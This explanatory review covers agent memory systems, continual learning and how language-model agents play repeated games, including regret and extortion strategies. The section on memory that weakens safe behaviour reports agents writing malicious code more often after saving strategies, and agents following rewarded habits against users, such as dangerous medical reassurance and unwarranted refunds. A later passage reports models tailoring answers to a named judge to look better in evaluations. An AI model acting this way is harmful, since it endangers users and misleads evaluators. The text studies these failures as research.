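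On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate applications such as email and a file system, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 per cent without adaptation. Adding solved examples to the context raised the score to 46.0, and GEPA, a method that repeatedly revises a prompt, raised it to 46.4. ACE reached 59.4 when the Reflector was given the correct answers and 57.2 when it was not. Building the playbook took 357 attempts and about 2.6 hours, while GEPA took 1,434 attempts and 15 hours.

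ACE worked without correct answers on AppWorld because the agent could see whether its code ran or crashed. Labelling terms in financial documents provides no such feedback. When ACE updated its playbook after each document, accuracy rose from 70.7 to 76.7 per cent if the system was then given the correct labels, but fell to 67.3 per cent if it was not. An agent that cannot tell whether it succeeded may do better without this kind of memory.

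ACE uses a fixed procedure to build the context. A successor, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), lets an agent revise that procedure as well as the context. It reports that training is 13.6 times faster than with ACE.

### Comparison with a plain history

A simpler option is to keep everything in one long context and save no separate lessons. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares this option with several memory systems on six sequences of related tasks. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names and whose prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. An agent that remembers these details needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database's owner renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

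A strong model might do well at such tasks without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system with and without its earlier experience, and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has gained 15 of the 60 points it could still have gained, or 25 per cent. The best system in the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a plain history, had an average gain of 25.4 per cent. The table shows the four systems that used GPT-5.4 with different kinds of memory. Mem0 extracts facts after each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. The notepad is a page of notes that the model keeps up to date.

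| Memory with GPT-5.4 | Gain (%) | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

The margins of error are too wide for the exact order to mean much, but none of the memory systems was clearly better than the plain history. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites several other 2026 studies in which memory systems failed to help or did harm.

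These results are hard to reconcile with ACE's large gains on AppWorld, but the two evaluations used different tasks, models and baselines. On AppWorld, ACE beat solved examples from a training set, whereas the plain history in the benchmark contained the agent's own attempts at closely related tasks. The benchmark's sequences were also only tens of tasks long, so the history fit easily into the context. A separate memory should be more useful to an agent that has worked for months and can no longer fit its history into one context.

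### Loss of detail through rewriting

Having a model rewrite a memory is the obvious way to keep it short, but it can sharply reduce accuracy. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier memory system, on AppWorld. After 60 updates, its memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next update, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the model achieved without any memory.

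The damage can also be gradual. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. They then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to the same puzzles. It still solved every puzzle when it processed all the solutions in one update, but accuracy fell to 53 per cent by the tenth round when it updated the memory after each puzzle.

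Nineteen puzzles is a small sample, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least once in ten attempts without memory. The model's average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 after one pass through the updates and 38.5 after ten. The drop is smaller than in the first experiment, but still large for a memory based entirely on correct answers.

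To find the cause, they limited what the model could see or do when it updated its lessons. The table gives accuracy after 400 steps.

| Rule for updates | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons freely | 43.2 |
| Add lessons only, with old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0 |
| Add lessons only, with old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6 |

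Banning rewriting alone improved results by only about 7 points, and hiding the old lessons as well added another 20, although Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging part. The model apparently copied mistakes from old lessons into new ones even when it could not edit the old ones. Some information was lost the first time the model summarised a record, since even the best lesson-writing variant did worse than using the records themselves.

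Stronger models had the same problem. In a further test, coding agents could inspect, revise or delete anything in their own memory. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 78 per cent without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80 per cent and fell to 68 after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40 to 58 per cent and then fell to 48, which was still better than without memory.

ReasoningBank avoids the worst of this because it only adds lessons. Its advantage over raw records may also depend on how many records the agent sees. Ouyang and colleagues retrieved one past task at a time, whereas Zhang, Lin and colleagues put many records into the context at once. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54 per cent of the time without memory, 79 per cent with ACE and 90 per cent with all the raw records. But on AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE's lessons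 than with any selection of records.

Agents cannot accumulate records forever, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge, so they will need some form of compression. *Use and Disuse* (2026) proposes different rules for events and knowledge. Each time the model condenses its memory, it retells past events in less detail, but it may not shorten knowledge it has already extracted. It may only merge identical items of knowledge or correct items using later information.

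### Wrong lessons and wrong cases

An agent that saves every lesson also saves the wrong ones. Suppose an export fails once because of a network fault, and the agent records the lesson that the export button is broken and the data should be copied by hand. Later runs copy the data by hand and succeed, so their records seem to confirm the lesson. If someone deletes the lesson, a model that summarises those records may well write it again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this cycle error reproduction. The agent's mistake resembles that of the bandit player who gives up on the better arm after one bad result, but it outlasts the context in which the agent made it.

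They propose storing only records and outcomes, and writing new guidance for each task. In their tests, this had a higher overall success rate than the other memory designs they compared, and the lowest average cost in model calls. But the records in this example would still contain no successful use of the button, so someone would have to make the agent try it again.

A lesson that was correct when the agent wrote it can also become wrong later. Asawa and colleagues found that agents in the database task often kept their early beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

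Even a correct lesson does harm if the harness loads it for the wrong task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's success rate was 49.7 per cent when it retrieved lessons from one past task, 46.0 with two and 44.4 with four. All three beat the 39.0 per cent without memory, but the additional, less similar tasks seem to have distracted the agent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues traced some failures in an online-shopping test to a single stored procedure, which led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. Removing that procedure raised the success rate.

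*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) attributes both problems to agents' tendency to follow the experience they retrieve, even when it is wrong or doesn't fit the task. Adding and deleting records more selectively improved results by an average of 10 percentage points across three agents.

### Memory that weakens safe behaviour

An agent's memory can also change how it responds to harmful requests, even if nobody has tampered with the memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software issues and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write malicious code. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

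The strategies came from legitimate work, so the memory had this effect without containing anything harmful. One possible reason is that a context full of advice on completing coding tasks makes the model more likely to treat the next request as another coding task. The before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the particular strategies mattered or whether any long text about coding would have had the same effect.

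A second experiment tested whether agents would copy habits that had earned good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In one, a medical agent whose history favoured reassurance advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the rewarded habit against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases, but never did so without the history. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage the mistake, so the result shows how strongly a misleading memory can affect an agent, not how often such memories arise.

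They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations and tested it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until the test at round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before that test, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to offer refunds freely. The experiment used only one agent and ten test questions, but it suggests that one rewarded mistake can be enough to make an agent less safe, and that an agent may pass several checks before its behaviour changes.

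Telling agents to treat memories as references and decide independently helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents with misleading memories, noisy tools and biased feedback, also found that fixed instructions in the prompt were not enough. If agents share their memories, one agent may start from a bad lesson that another learned.

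### Can saved text replace new weights?

Researchers disagree about whether external memory can give an agent continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills throughout its use. Proponents point out that a trained model can already program, negotiate and read a manual. They argue that in most jobs it lacks only local information, such as how a company names its tables or which supplier sends invoices late, and that text can supply this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues add that changing a context generally takes fewer resources than changing weights, that people can read a context and delete wrong or private items from it, and that one model can use notes written by another.

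Updating a network's weights to learn new tasks can make it worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It can also weaken safe behaviour. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks and found that all of them had become less safe. They tried to repair one model with additional safety training, which reversed only part of the loss.

The case against using text as memory is that extended learning can build skills that text cannot convey. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, began with random weights and reached expert level without studying expert games, by playing against itself and adjusting its weights. Its later skills built on its earlier ones. A beginner with a surgeon's complete notes would still lack much of the surgeon's skill, which depends on how years of practice have changed the surgeon's perception and judgment. By the same argument,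 a model with fixed weights can look up any number of facts but must interpret them with the concepts it had when training ended, so a longer context would not help it master a science with wholly unfamiliar concepts.

The reply to the sceptics is that a model can reason at length, write down the results and build on them in later runs, much as scientists build on published work. How far this can go depends on whether the model can form a new concept from text and then use it as fluently as one from its training. Some models struggle with reversed labels but improve once training has updated their weights, which supports the sceptics, though those were mostly small models. Many jobs may also never need a fundamentally new concept, in which case text would be enough for them even if the sceptics are right about science.

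No experiment described here settles whether agents learn better through saved text, weight updates or both. Asawa and colleagues found that current systems use their experience poorly, but they tested only methods that work through the context. A fair comparison would give the same model the same sequence of experience and the same computing budget under each approach.

Some methods fall between the two. Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI presented in February 2026, turns a document into a small weight update. It uses LoRA, a technique that leaves a layer's large table of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

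W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the addition needs 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. Developers normally find those numbers through many steps of training. Doc-to-LoRA instead uses a second network, trained in advance, that reads the document and produces them directly. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context.

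This counts as in-weight learning, but it serves much the same purpose as a saved note. Dherin and colleagues' proof that a context can act like a temporary low-rank change of weights makes the boundary between in-weight and in-context learning look even less clear. Sceptics can fairly object that storing a document's contents, in whatever form, is not the same as developing expertise. The method also loses some advantages of text, since a developer can read a note and delete one wrong line but cannot do that with 65,536 numbers.

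## How language models play repeated games

Non-stationarity arises in a game when a co-player changes in response to what the agent has learned, whereas the database in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark changed halfway through regardless of what the agent had learned. To measure how well an agent learns in a game like this, researchers often start with regret, which they also use for bandit problems.

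### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

In a repeated game, regret is how much more a player would have earned by repeating the best single action in every round, against the moves the co-player actually made. If the player chooses *a*ₜ in round *t*, the co-player chooses *b*ₜ, and *u* is the player's payoff, then regret after *T* rounds is

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

A no-regret learner is a player whose average regret per round, R(T)/T, falls to zero or below as the game goes on, whatever the co-player does. Its total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

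Suppose all the players learn this way, and someone picks one of the past rounds at random. A player's average regret is the most it could expect to gain in that round by switching to a single action chosen before the draw, while the others' moves stayed the same. Once average regret has vanished for everyone, no player can expect to gain from such a switch, and the distribution of the players' joint moves over past rounds is called a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) gives the general result.

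Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the latter lets players coordinate their moves. Suppose two agents each earn 1 when they use the same file format and nothing when they don't, and both use format A in odd rounds and format B in even ones. An agent that stuck to one format would match the other only half the time, so neither has a reason to do so. The record of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the agents keep switching formats.

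In the prisoner's dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the co-player cooperates and 1 more if it defects, so every round in which a player cooperates adds at least 1 to its regret. A player that cooperates in a tenth of all rounds therefore has an average regret of at least 0.1, and its average regret can approach zero only if the fraction of rounds in which it cooperates also approaches zero.

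### What regret leaves out

Two players who cooperate for 100 rounds earn 300 each. Constant defection against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so each player has a regret of 200. This calculation holds the co-player's moves fixed. A sensible co-player would have stopped cooperating with a constant defector, so the player could not have earned the extra 200.

Policy regret, which Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, analysed for games, takes the co-player's reaction into account:

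P(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ(a, …, a)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Here *b*ₜ(*a*, …, *a*) is the move the co-player would have made in round *t* if the player had chosen *a* all along. Against tit for tat, the two measures rank the simplest strategies in opposite order.

| Strategy over 100 rounds | Earnings | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

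Low regret in this game is therefore a sign of defection rather than cooperation. Low policy regret does not guarantee cooperation either, because constant defection has no policy regret against a co-player that always defects. Arora and colleagues also proved that when both players use no-regret algorithms that react only slightly to a few recent moves, as most natural ones do, both also end up with low policy regret. Two such learners can end in mutual defection with both low regret and low policy regret.

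Policy regret still compares the player only with fixed actions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the player with strategies that can respond to past moves. In a 100-round game against tit for tat, the best such strategy cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, which earns 302. Two tit-for-tat players each earn only 2 less than that. The gap stays at 2 however long the game is, so their average regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer.

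Low regret is harder to guarantee under the more realistic comparison. Some co-players respond to a single defection by defecting in every later round, so a player who finds this out by defecting once may receive lower payoffs for the rest of the game. Liu and colleagues therefore had to limit how much the players' strategies could depend on the past to guarantee low regret. Their algorithms, which are not language models, reached more cooperative outcomes in games such as the stag hunt, where two players do best if both take the risk of working together.

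### Do LLM agents have regret?

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models behave like no-regret learners without special training. In most of their experiments, a model repeatedly divided its probability between two options and then saw each option's loss, from 0 to 10. The prompt included all the past losses and an instruction to use them, but did not mention regret.

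The losses were random, followed a steady trend, or rose and fell in a wave, except in the games, where they depended on what other copies of the model did. Agents saw how each of their own actions would have fared in each round, but not the table of payoffs. The two-player games were of six standard types, including the prisoner's dilemma, with 20 runs of each. There were also 50 three-player and 50 four-player games with random payoffs.

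For each setting, the researchers fitted a curve in which regret grows in proportion to *t*ᵏ. If *k* is 1, doubling the number of rounds doubles the regret, so average regret per round does not fall. If *k* is 0.65, doubling the rounds multiplies regret by only about 1.57. The table gives *k* over 25 rounds.

| Setting | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Random losses, uniform | 0.65 | 0.92 |
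| Random losses, bell-shaped | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Steady trend | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Wave | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Two-player games | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Three-player games | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Four-player games | 0.80 | 0.93 |

GPT-4 often had lower regret than two standard no-regret algorithms, which favour the option with the best record but avoid relying on it completely. Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which were tested only on the four kinds of loss sequence, had values between 0.84 and 0.99. The upper end of that range is hardly different from steady growth in regret, and 25 rounds are too few to show long-run behaviour. GPT-4o did well on random losses over 100 rounds, with values of 0.47 and 0.56. Its values were 0.85 and 0.86 over 500 rounds when it saw only the total loss for each option.

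Park and colleagues then tried sequences designed to be difficult. In a textbook example, the better option alternates every round, so an algorithm that always picks the option with the best record so far does badly. GPT-4 detected the pattern and had negative regret, meaning it did better than any fixed choice. When the researchers added noise to a similar alternating sequence, the fitted *k* rose to 1.96 for GPT-4 and 2.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

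The other failure came against an opponent that saw the model's probabilities, then gave the likelier option a loss of 10 and the other a loss of 0. A player that put all its weight on one option each time would lose 250 over 25 rounds. The two options' losses add up to 250, so the better fixed option would have lost at most 125, and the player's regret would be at least 125. A player could avoid most of this regret by staying close to even odds and leaning towards each option equally often. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did not do this, and their values of *k* were 1.13 and 1.08. A co-player that can predict an agent's next move could exploit the agent in the same way.

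The format of the history also mattered. In one 500-round sequence, the better option alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 had lower regret than the standard algorithms when it saw the full history, but much higher regret when it saw only totals. But in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bandit task, GPT-4 explored well only when it saw averages. A summary can help when the options never change, but it removes the order of events, which an agent needs to notice that a co-player has changed its behaviour.

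Park and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict text have low regret because their training text contains many records of people's noisy information about their options, followed by the choice that was in fact best. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions about those records, a model that predicts them perfectly would behave like a known no-regret algorithm. They call this explanation highly hypothetical because developers have not published the training data.

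### Training a model to lower its regret

To fix these failures, Park and colleagues proposed a training objective called regret-loss. A model's highest regret over all possible sequences of losses would be the ideal objective, but it is too hard to compute, so they generate sequences at random, calculate the model's regret on each, and adjust its weights to reduce that regret, giving more importance to the sequences with the highest regret. Training this way requires no examples of correct decisions, because the sequence itself determines the regret.

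Small transformers trained to read and write only numbers had a lower *k* than GPT-4's 1.96 on the noisy alternating sequence. It was 0.75 for a single-layer network and 0.55 for a larger one. A second statistical check, which tested whether average regret fell from round to round, was inconclusive for both small networks.

Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*. A model makes several attempts at a decision task described in words, and the researchers train it on the attempts with the lowest regret, including its written reasoning. They then repeat the process. They report better decisions from Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, including on tasks with different numbers of rounds and options.

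None of those tasks had a co-player that could respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, training that lowers regret would, if anything, teach an agent to defect. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) supports this concern by showing that a very simple network trained with regret-loss can end up playing close to the best response to its co-player's average past behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, that response is always defection.

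### Newer models and longer games

The models in the original regret study are now old. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, play five games against each other, with 20 runs per condition. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, then continued after each round with probability 0.75.

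In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, the moves were called J (cooperate) and F (defect). Each player earned 3 if both chose J and 0 if both chose F. If only one chose F, that player earned 5 and the other lost 5. By the same calculation as for the data swap, cooperation can last if δ, the probability of another round, is at least 0.4. The value of 0.75 was well above that.

Kang compared three procedures. In the first, the model chose a move directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the co-player's next move before choosing its own. In the third, it inferred which strategy from a list the co-player was using, and the procedure then simulated future rounds to find a good reply. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched any equilibrium, and how often it matched a cooperative strategy described in the prompt, which was to cooperate, punish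 a defection for three rounds and then forgive.

| Procedure | Any equilibrium (%) | Cooperation (%) | Cooperation, payoffs hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Predict, then choose | 100 | 0 | 15.0 |
| Infer and plan | 100 | 99.5 | 72.7 |

The first column counts mutual defection as a success, so it shows little about cooperation. In the cooperation tests, the two simpler procedures failed completely when the payoffs were known, even though the prompt encouraged the model to expect its co-player to follow the cooperative strategy. Predicting the co-player's next move doesn't help in this game, because defection is the best response to either move. A player has to consider how its move will affect later rounds, and ordinary regret leaves out that effect too.

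Kang also proved that agents of the third type eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that the co-player's real strategy is on their list from the start. Falck and colleagues' tests cast doubt on the first assumption over long runs, at least for older models, and the second may not hold when an agent meets a stranger. The experiments show that a model can sustain cooperation when it has a suitable list, a planning procedure and a description of the goal, but not that two agents without these aids would begin to cooperate.

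Asking a model to reason in writing may not be enough to make it play well. In bandit tasks reported in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma 2 27B reasoned correctly 87 per cent of the time, but in 58 per cent of those cases it still picked the option that looked best among those it had tried. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning lowered regret in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

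Other models have cooperated more readily. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Depending on the tournament, a match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, which corresponds to a δ of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. In the data-swap game described earlier, cooperation can last only if δ is at least 0.5, so an agent should cooperate at the first two values and defect at the third. Google's Gemini agent did switch to defection when the chance of ending was 75 per cent, but the OpenAI agent kept trying to cooperate. Anthropic's agent was particularly forgiving in a tournament among the three language models and a random player.

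These agents faced different opponents and instructions from Kang's, so the contrast does not show that some models are cooperative by nature. Kang also cites earlier experiments in which cooperation appeared but depended on the opponent and on small changes to the prompt.

### Knowing who the co-player is

An agent that knows its co-player's identity has some evidence about its strategy before the first move. Suppose an agent expects a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against either tit for tat or a constant defector. If it plays tit for tat itself, it will earn 30 against the first and 9 against the second. If it always defects, it will earn 14 or 10. Tit for tat is the better choice if the chance of meeting another tit-for-tat player, *p*, satisfies

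30p + 9(1 − p) > 14p + 10(1 − p)

This holds whenever *p* is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. A name that raised the agent's estimate from 2 to 10 per cent would therefore change its best strategy.

*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify one another from a single answer, such as a piece of code or a summary. It used models from five families, including GPT, Claude and Llama. Models recognised their own family best, and many correctly identified more than 90 per cent of its answers. But on mathematics answers, the GPT models scored only 0.37 out of 1 for recognising their own family on a measure that also penalises wrongly attributing other models' answers to it. Models may simply name their own family too often.

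Familiarity also helped, with accuracy averaging 33.8 per cent for models released before the identifying model's training data ended and 14.9 per cent for newer ones. An agent is therefore unlikely to recognise a recent model from one message, although it could learn the model's name from a profile or signature.

When models did learn the name, they often changed their behaviour. In one test, a model wrote an explanation to help another solve mathematics problems. Telling the writer which model would read it raised the accuracy of weaker solvers, such as Mistral 7B, by up to 10 per cent, but made almost no difference to stronger solvers or when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanation. In another, models adapted their answers to a named judge's preferences, which could make a model look better in an evaluation without improving its answers.

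Choi and colleagues studied help and persuasion rather than repeated games, so their results do not show whether a model would cooperate more with a co-player it recognised. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, all three companies' agents cooperated at or near their highest rates when they mostly faced one another. They may have been responding to the others' moves, so this result does not show that they recognised their co-players or that a co-player's identity affected their choices.

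### Are the models reciting?

Textbooks, articles and online discussions have covered the prisoner's dilemma for decades. A model that cooperates first and then copies its co-player may have recognised the game and repeated a famous strategy, without learning anything from the moves.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* argues against this by pointing out that the agents played differently even though their models had presumably all been trained on the same literature. That is weak evidence, because the literature describes many strategies and different training could lead models to favour different ones. Gemini's change of strategy in short matches is not conclusive either, since textbooks also explain that cooperation depends on players expecting enough future rounds.

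Disguising the game is a better test. Kang replaced the usual names of the moves with letters, changed the payoffs and, in one experiment, withheld them. Neutral names are a sensible precaution, since descriptive ones misled models in Austin and colleagues' experiments. But Kang did not compare the disguised game with the familiar version. Because the prompt described the cooperative strategy, his results show that a model can carry out a strategy under new names, but not that it can find one itself.

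The random games in Park, Liu and colleagues' study provide stronger evidence against recitation. These games had three or four players and random payoffs, and GPT-4 wasn't shown the payoff table, so it had no famous strategy to repeat. Its regret still grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so it must have used the results in its context. The general method, such as favouring the action with the best average payoff, may still have come from its training text.

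The alternating losses suggest that this ability is limited. GPT-4 did very well on the textbook sequence and badly on the noisy version. It may have already learned the textbook sequence, or it may have found a regular pattern easier to continue. Either way, its success on that sequence was a poor predictor of how it would do on a slightly different one.

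## Shaping a partner that learns in context

An agent that adapts to its co-player gives the co-player some control over what it learns. Suppose a buying agent's notes show that a supplier delivered on time when the agent accepted the first price and late when it haggled, so the agent starts accepting the first price. If the supplier delayed the late orders on purpose, it has changed the agent's behaviour without changing the agent's weights or instructions. Researchers call this shaping, which means acting to influence what a co-player learns.

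Shaping can benefit both sides. A player who answers every defection with a defection may teach its co-player to cooperate. The supplier in this example instead used shaping to get a larger share for itself, and game theory can be used to calculate how much a player can gain this way.

### Extortion in numbers

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player, the extortioner, can force an unequal division of the gains from cooperation. Its main example uses the same payoffs as the data swap: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. The extortioner uses a memory-one strategy, which depends only on the previous round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only the extortioner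 did, 7/26 if only the co-player did, and 0 if both defected.

Suppose the co-player always cooperates, and let *c* be the long-run share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates too. The extortioner cooperates again after 11/13 of those rounds and after 7/26 of the others, so

c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), which gives c = 7/11

The co-player therefore averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 per round. The extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73. If the co-player always defects instead, the extortioner never cooperates again after the first round of mutual defection, and each player then earns 1 per round.

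| Co-player's behaviour | Co-player's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

In each row, the extortioner's gain over 1 is three times the co-player's. The next table shows why. Its last column compares the extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round with its move in the current round, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

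| Outcome (extortioner, co-player) | Extortioner's gain over 1 | Co-player's gain over 1 | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × co-player's | Change in extortioner's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 |
| Cooperates, defects | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 |
| Defects, cooperates | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each change is 1/26 of the number to its left. Over a long game, the changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. The numbers in the fourth column must then average zero as well. If *s*ₓ is the extortioner's average payoff and *s*ᵧ the co-player's, this means

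sₓ − 1 = 3(sᵧ − 1)

This argument holds however the co-player chooses its moves, so the co-player cannot break the relation by using a longer memory or suddenly changing strategy. Press and Dyson proved the relation using a determinant that equals zero, so strategies that enforce it are called zero-determinant strategies.

The relation also gives the co-player a reason to cooperate, because the co-player receives a quarter of whatever the pair earns above 2, their total from mutual defection. Press and Dyson found that the co-player's best response is to cooperate in every round.

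The extortioner can choose a factor other than 3. With a factor of 5, the extortioner averages 3.94 against a co-player that always cooperates, and the co-player averages 1.59. As the factor grows, the extortioner's average approaches 4.33 and the co-player's approaches 1, which leaves the co-player no reason to cooperate. Strategies with a factor of 1, such as tit for tat, give both players equal shares.

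A related strategy fixes the co-player's average score, whatever the co-player does. For example, a player who cooperates with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after the same four outcomes fixes it at 2. Press and Dyson point out that a player could slowly vary such a strategy to reward any pattern in the co-player's behavior, such as some property of its last 1,000 moves. An adaptive co-player could then learn a habit that has no value in the game itself.

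### When extortion pays

Extortion works only if the co-player adapts in the right way. Press and Dyson simulated a co-player that kept making small changes to its strategy to raise its own score against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. The extortioner reached its maximum score of 3.94 in all ten versions of the simulation.

A co-player that understands the extortioner's strategy may refuse to cooperate. With an extortion factor of 3, constant defection lowers the co-player's payoff by about 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73, so the extortioner may eventually offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner never changes its strategy. An agent trained only to lower its ordinary regret would also defect.

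Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected to claims that extortion had replaced tit for tat as the best way to play. He cited a computer tournament by Stewart and Plotkin with about 20 strategies. A strategy with an extortion factor of 2 came second to last in total points, even though it outscored its opponent in more matches than any strategy except constant defection. Tit for tat almost never outscores an opponent, but it collects many points by cooperating with willing opponents. Tit for tat and an extortioner end up defecting against each other.

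Extortion is better suited to a long game against a single co-player that can adapt, as people can. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, paired people with computer programs. The extortionate program earned more than a generous one when the game was long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer.

### Two extortioners

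If both players use the strategy with a factor of 3 and never change it, neither cooperates again after a round of mutual defection. Starting from mutual cooperation, they reach mutual defection in about seven rounds on average, and each earns 1 per round from then on. The algebra also gives a payoff of 1, because each player's gain over 1 would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero.

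This is a serious weakness in a population where extortioners often meet. *The Art of War*, a study of strategies with longer memories, cites earlier work by Adami and Hintze in which zero-determinant strategies were generally unstable under evolution. These strategies could still be effective if players could identify one another's type and adjust their play, including against their own type.

If only one of the two extortioners adapts, it will end up with 1.91 and the other with 3.73. Equal cooperation requires both to change. Each has a reason to start, because while the other's strategy stays fixed, the one that adapts keeps a quarter of any joint gain and so does better by occasionally cooperating after mutual defection than by continuing to defect. But once both have changed, neither is playing the original strategy, so this calculation no longer applies. Whether they reach full cooperation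 then depends on how they learn.

### Agents that take account of learning

An ordinary reinforcement learner treats its co-player as a fixed part of the environment. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in which an agent also considers how its co-player will learn. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the two agents' weights, and *J*₁ and *J*₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts φ₁ to raise *J*₁(φ₁, φ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts φ₁ to raise

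J₁(φ₁, φ₂ + α ∂J₂/∂φ₂)

The added term is the co-player's next learning step, with α as the step size. Because this step depends on φ₁, the LOLA learner can favour behaviour that leads the co-player to learn something that benefits the LOLA learner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA learners learned tit for tat. The method requires access to the co-player's weights and an assumption about how the co-player learns.

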